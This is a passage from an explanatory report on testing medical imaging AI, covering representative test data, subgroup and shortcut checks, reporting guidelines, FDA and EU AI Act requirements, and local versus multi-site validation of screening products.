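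These margins account only for chance. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) point out in *Show and tell* that confidence intervals reflect the amount of data and show little about whether the data are representative. They think researchers' assumptions about representativeness are often too optimistic. Collecting ten times as many images from unrepresentative scanners would narrow the interval but leave the estimate biased.

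### Report groups, suspected shortcuts and rejected images

Researchers should name the subgroups in advance and report the number of diseased patients in each. If they compare 20 unrelated groups and the product works equally well in all of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one comparison will show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level.

The same report should include results for patients without each suspected shortcut. For a pneumothorax model, this means comparing all the controls with patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain. Excluding controls who have drains would hide false alarms caused by drains, as in the MedCLIP audit. Sanayei and colleagues built such a check into their local test set, with a separate category of 40 images for cues that may mislead a model.

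Performance needs to be calculated on all images, including those the product rejects. Suppose 100 women have cancer, and a product rejects the exams of 10 and finds the cancer in 81 of the other 90. Its sensitivity is 90% on the exams it accepted, but it found only 81% of all the cancers. If human readers take over the rejected exams, the combined sensitivity may be higher than 81%, but they will still have more work than one would expect from the 90% figure.

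### What reporting guidelines cover

Researchers have agreed on several guidelines that cover these points. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test a prediction model. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for papers on diagnostic accuracy, with 18 new or modified items. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides questions for judging a study, 18 of them about testing a finished model.

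| Point | TRIPOD+AI | STARD-AI | PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | Describe it and the model's purpose | Describe the intended use | Rate how well the patients match the reader's own use |
| Representativeness | Describe how representative the data are | State whether the distribution of disease matches the intended population | Did the inclusions and exclusions give a representative dataset? |
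| Sample size | Justify it | State the intended size and how the researchers chose it | Is there evidence that it was reasonable? |
| Scanners | No separate item | Give the manufacturer and model | No separate question |
| Threshold | Explain it when developing a model | State whether the researchers fixed it in advance | No separate question |
| Difference from training data | Identify the differences | Assess how an external dataset differs | No separate question |
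| Subgroups | Report results for key groups | Describe any analysis of bias, if done | No separate question |

The wording for STARD-AI comes from a copy of the checklist that one research team completed, *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*. The team entered page references for the item on representativeness but left the rows for sample size and analysis of bias blank. *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol with its own copy of the checklist, marks 14 items as new, including those on representativeness and external data.

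A fourth set of recommendations, STANDING Together, covers datasets. Alderman and colleagues developed its 29 recommendations with more than 350 people from 58 countries. Dataset creators should explain how they sampled the data, which groups are missing and why, and how equipment or practice changed over time. According to HTN's *Research study involving 350 experts from 58 countries offers recommendations* (2025), dataset users should identify in advance the groups at risk of worse performance and explain why the data suit the intended population.

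These guidelines make faults easier to see but do not prevent them. Collins and colleagues stress that TRIPOD+AI covers how to report a study, not how to conduct it. A paper could follow every item and still use an unrepresentative test set, as long as it describes the set openly. PROBAST+AI goes further by helping readers judge whether a study is biased. Applicability is a separate rating, so a reader in London can rate a sound study of Manchester patients well for bias but poorly for applicability.

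Neither TRIPOD+AI nor STARD-AI has an item that requires a test for shortcuts. PROBAST+AI comes close with a question about whether a model's inputs would be available when doctors intend to use it. A recorded input such as "has a chest drain" would fail, because doctors insert drains after the diagnosis. An image model's input is the X-ray, which is available, so the model passes even if it relies on a drain visible in it. Reviewers would do better to apply the question to everything visible in the image.

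Researchers have also been slow to follow advice on validation. Marconi and Cabitza searched nine leading medical informatics journals for papers on machine learning from 2010 to 2023 and found that 3.7% mentioned external validation. The search covered only titles, abstracts and keywords, so it missed papers that mentioned external validation only in the main text. Of the 239 papers that did mention it, 232 came from the last five years of that period.

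### What regulators require or propose

The clearest U.S. proposal on representative test data is the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which in mid-2026 the agency still marked as non-binding and not for implementation. According to MedTech Dive, the draft advises manufacturers to "ensure that the validation data sufficiently represents the intended use (target) population". Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, a legal summary, adds that the test data should come from different sites than the training data. Manufacturers should also plan their subgroup analyses in advance, including by clinical site and by equipment.

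Those two subgroups would address the largest errors in the Swedish mammography experiment, which came from the make of scanner. But manufacturers do not have to follow a draft. An earlier FDA agenda put the final version on its B-list, for guidance that the agency publishes if resources allow. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

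The FDA's final guidance on software updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a product and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. How well such a plan protects patients depends on its test data, since a manufacturer that reuses an unrepresentative test set will repeat the original error with each update. For devices based on generative AI, including the vision-language models discussed earlier, the FDA (2026) has so far issued a discussion paper asking for comments on testing and monitoring.

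The EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-quality training data, as Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026) describe in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*. Article 10 applies this requirement to test data too. Data for high-risk systems must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and must take account of the place and setting of use. The Act uses "validation data" as engineers do, for data that help tune a model, and "testing data" for data used in an independent check before sale.

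Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets no sample size and does not require data from another hospital. It also does not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 would apply Article 10 to them from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028.

In 2021, researchers reviewing studies for the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers on screening programmes, concluded that the evidence was not good enough to judge how accurate AI would be in breast screening. The UK pilot offers a more detailed example of how to test AI, but its researchers' recommendations are not legally binding.

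### One large test or repeated local tests

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argued in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that testing a model elsewhere cannot establish that it is safe or useful at a particular hospital. Patients, equipment and practice differ between hospitals and change over time, and developers update their models. Youssef and colleagues proposed that each hospital test a model before using it and keep testing it while it is in use.

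Van Calster and colleagues agree that performance varies between places and over time, and conclude that no model is ever finally validated. They recommend putting more weight on large, well-run studies at many sites, which can measure how much performance varies, and on monitoring and updating models. Collins and colleagues repeat the claim that there is "no such thing as a validated prediction model". Neither side treats a single external test as final proof, but they disagree about how useful evidence from other sites is to a hospital.

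The case for local testing is strongest for thresholds. At the London screening services, about two weeks of local data were enough to show that the threshold was wrong and to reset it. Sanayei and colleagues also found large gaps when they tested four models on just 410 local chest X-rays, with sensitivity about 21% below the developers' figures and specificity about 10% below.

Part of that set was deliberately difficult, so the overall gap does not measure performance on ordinary patients. To measure that, their method includes a group of randomly chosen images. They estimate that this group must be at least about 1% of the 40,000 cases their site handles in a year.

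The number of images needed depends heavily on prevalence. The hospitals wanted to flag any abnormality, which they expected in half of all chest X-rays. The researchers calculated that 136 random images would include 68 abnormal ones, enough to show that a model with an expected sensitivity of 95% had a sensitivity above 85%. In breast screening at 0.8% prevalence, finding 68 cancers would take about 8,500 exams.

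A small hospital that screens 2,000 women a year would see about 16 cancers, so its estimate of an 85% sensitivity would have a margin of error of about 17 points. An AI that missed twice as many cancers as expected could easily go unnoticed for a year. The hospital could still measure the AI's false positive rate to within about 1 point. Local tests at small hospitals are therefore good at catching a badly set threshold but often can't show that the AI misses too many cancers.

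A larger test at a single site does not solve the problem that Youssef and colleagues raise. If a product's true sensitivity averages 85% across hospitals, with a standard deviation of 5 points, it would be below 75% or above 95% at about one hospital in 20. Testing more women at one site gives a more precise estimate for that site, but only tests at several sites can reveal this variation.

A lack of staff and money is a further obstacle. Hussein and colleagues found that existing guidance on managing healthcare AI mostly suits large academic hospitals. They also report that, among US hospitals that use predictive models, two-thirds check the models' accuracy and only half check them for bias. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe, who named a lack of resources as one of the biggest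 difficulties. Most of their AI projects were not yet in full clinical use.

The most common monitoring method was to manually compare the AI's past results with radiologists' reports. This is cheap but open to verification bias, because the radiologist's report is the only check on the AI. A hospital can reduce the bias by also checking the AI against biopsy results and later diagnoses, but this takes longer.

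Radiology societies recommend re-evaluating AI at least once a year, according to Chow and colleagues, who also suggest regional networks to support small hospitals. By pooling their cases, twelve hospitals that each screen 2,000 women a year would have about 192 cancers, nearly the 196 in the example above. Each hospital would still need its own check on false alarms, because a pooled result could hide the effect of an unusual scanner at one hospital.

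The most practical approach combines large multi-site studies with local checks. The studies can estimate sensitivity, performance in rare groups and variation between hospitals. Each hospital can then check its own threshold, scanners and rejected images before using the product, and repeat these checks each year and after every change to the software or equipment. For common findings, such as any abnormality on a chest X-ray, a hospital can also measure sensitivity itself. Without external tests, most small hospitals could not tell how many rare cancers a product misses.

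### Which requirement answers which failure

| Failure | Requirement that addresses it |
|---|---|
| The test set has too many advanced or clear-cut cases | Consecutive patients, or known sampling fractions with weights |
| The threshold suits other scanners | A local check of the false positive rate before use |
| The study counts cancers that only the AI found as false alarms | Long follow-up that the researchers fix in advance |
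| A good average hides a weak group | An enriched sample of that group |
| The model relies on a visible treatment | Separate results for untreated patients |
| The product rejects difficult exams | Results that include every eligible patient |
| The model has already seen the test images | Data that the developers have never held, with checks for copies |
| An update changes the scores | A repeat test on stored representative data and a new local check |

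Some failures can go undetected under any sampling plan. If clinicians at the target clinic draw on the skin around every suspicious lesion before they photograph it, every malignant lesion in the clinic's images will have ink around it. A model that detects ink will then have a good average score, and that score will be correct for the clinic, but researchers will have no unmarked cancers to test the model on. The model would fail when the clinic changed this routine. Researchers can check whether a model relies on ink by editing the ink out of images or by photographing new patients before anyone marks their skin.

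A consecutive cohort also includes only people who use the service. Alderman and colleagues point out that barriers to care leave underserved groups out of data from routine practice. If a screening programme later reaches women who had not attended before, its old consecutive test set may no longer represent its patients.

A representative sample cannot correct a reference standard that misses some disease in all kinds of patients, such as slow-growing cancers that no doctor finds during follow-up. It also cannot show how doctors will respond to the AI. In the PRAIM study, radiologists rejected more than half of the AI's warnings about exams they had judged normal, so the number of cancers a product can flag differs from the number that will be diagnosed. Measuring the number diagnosed requires a prospective study in which radiologists use the product on their own patients.
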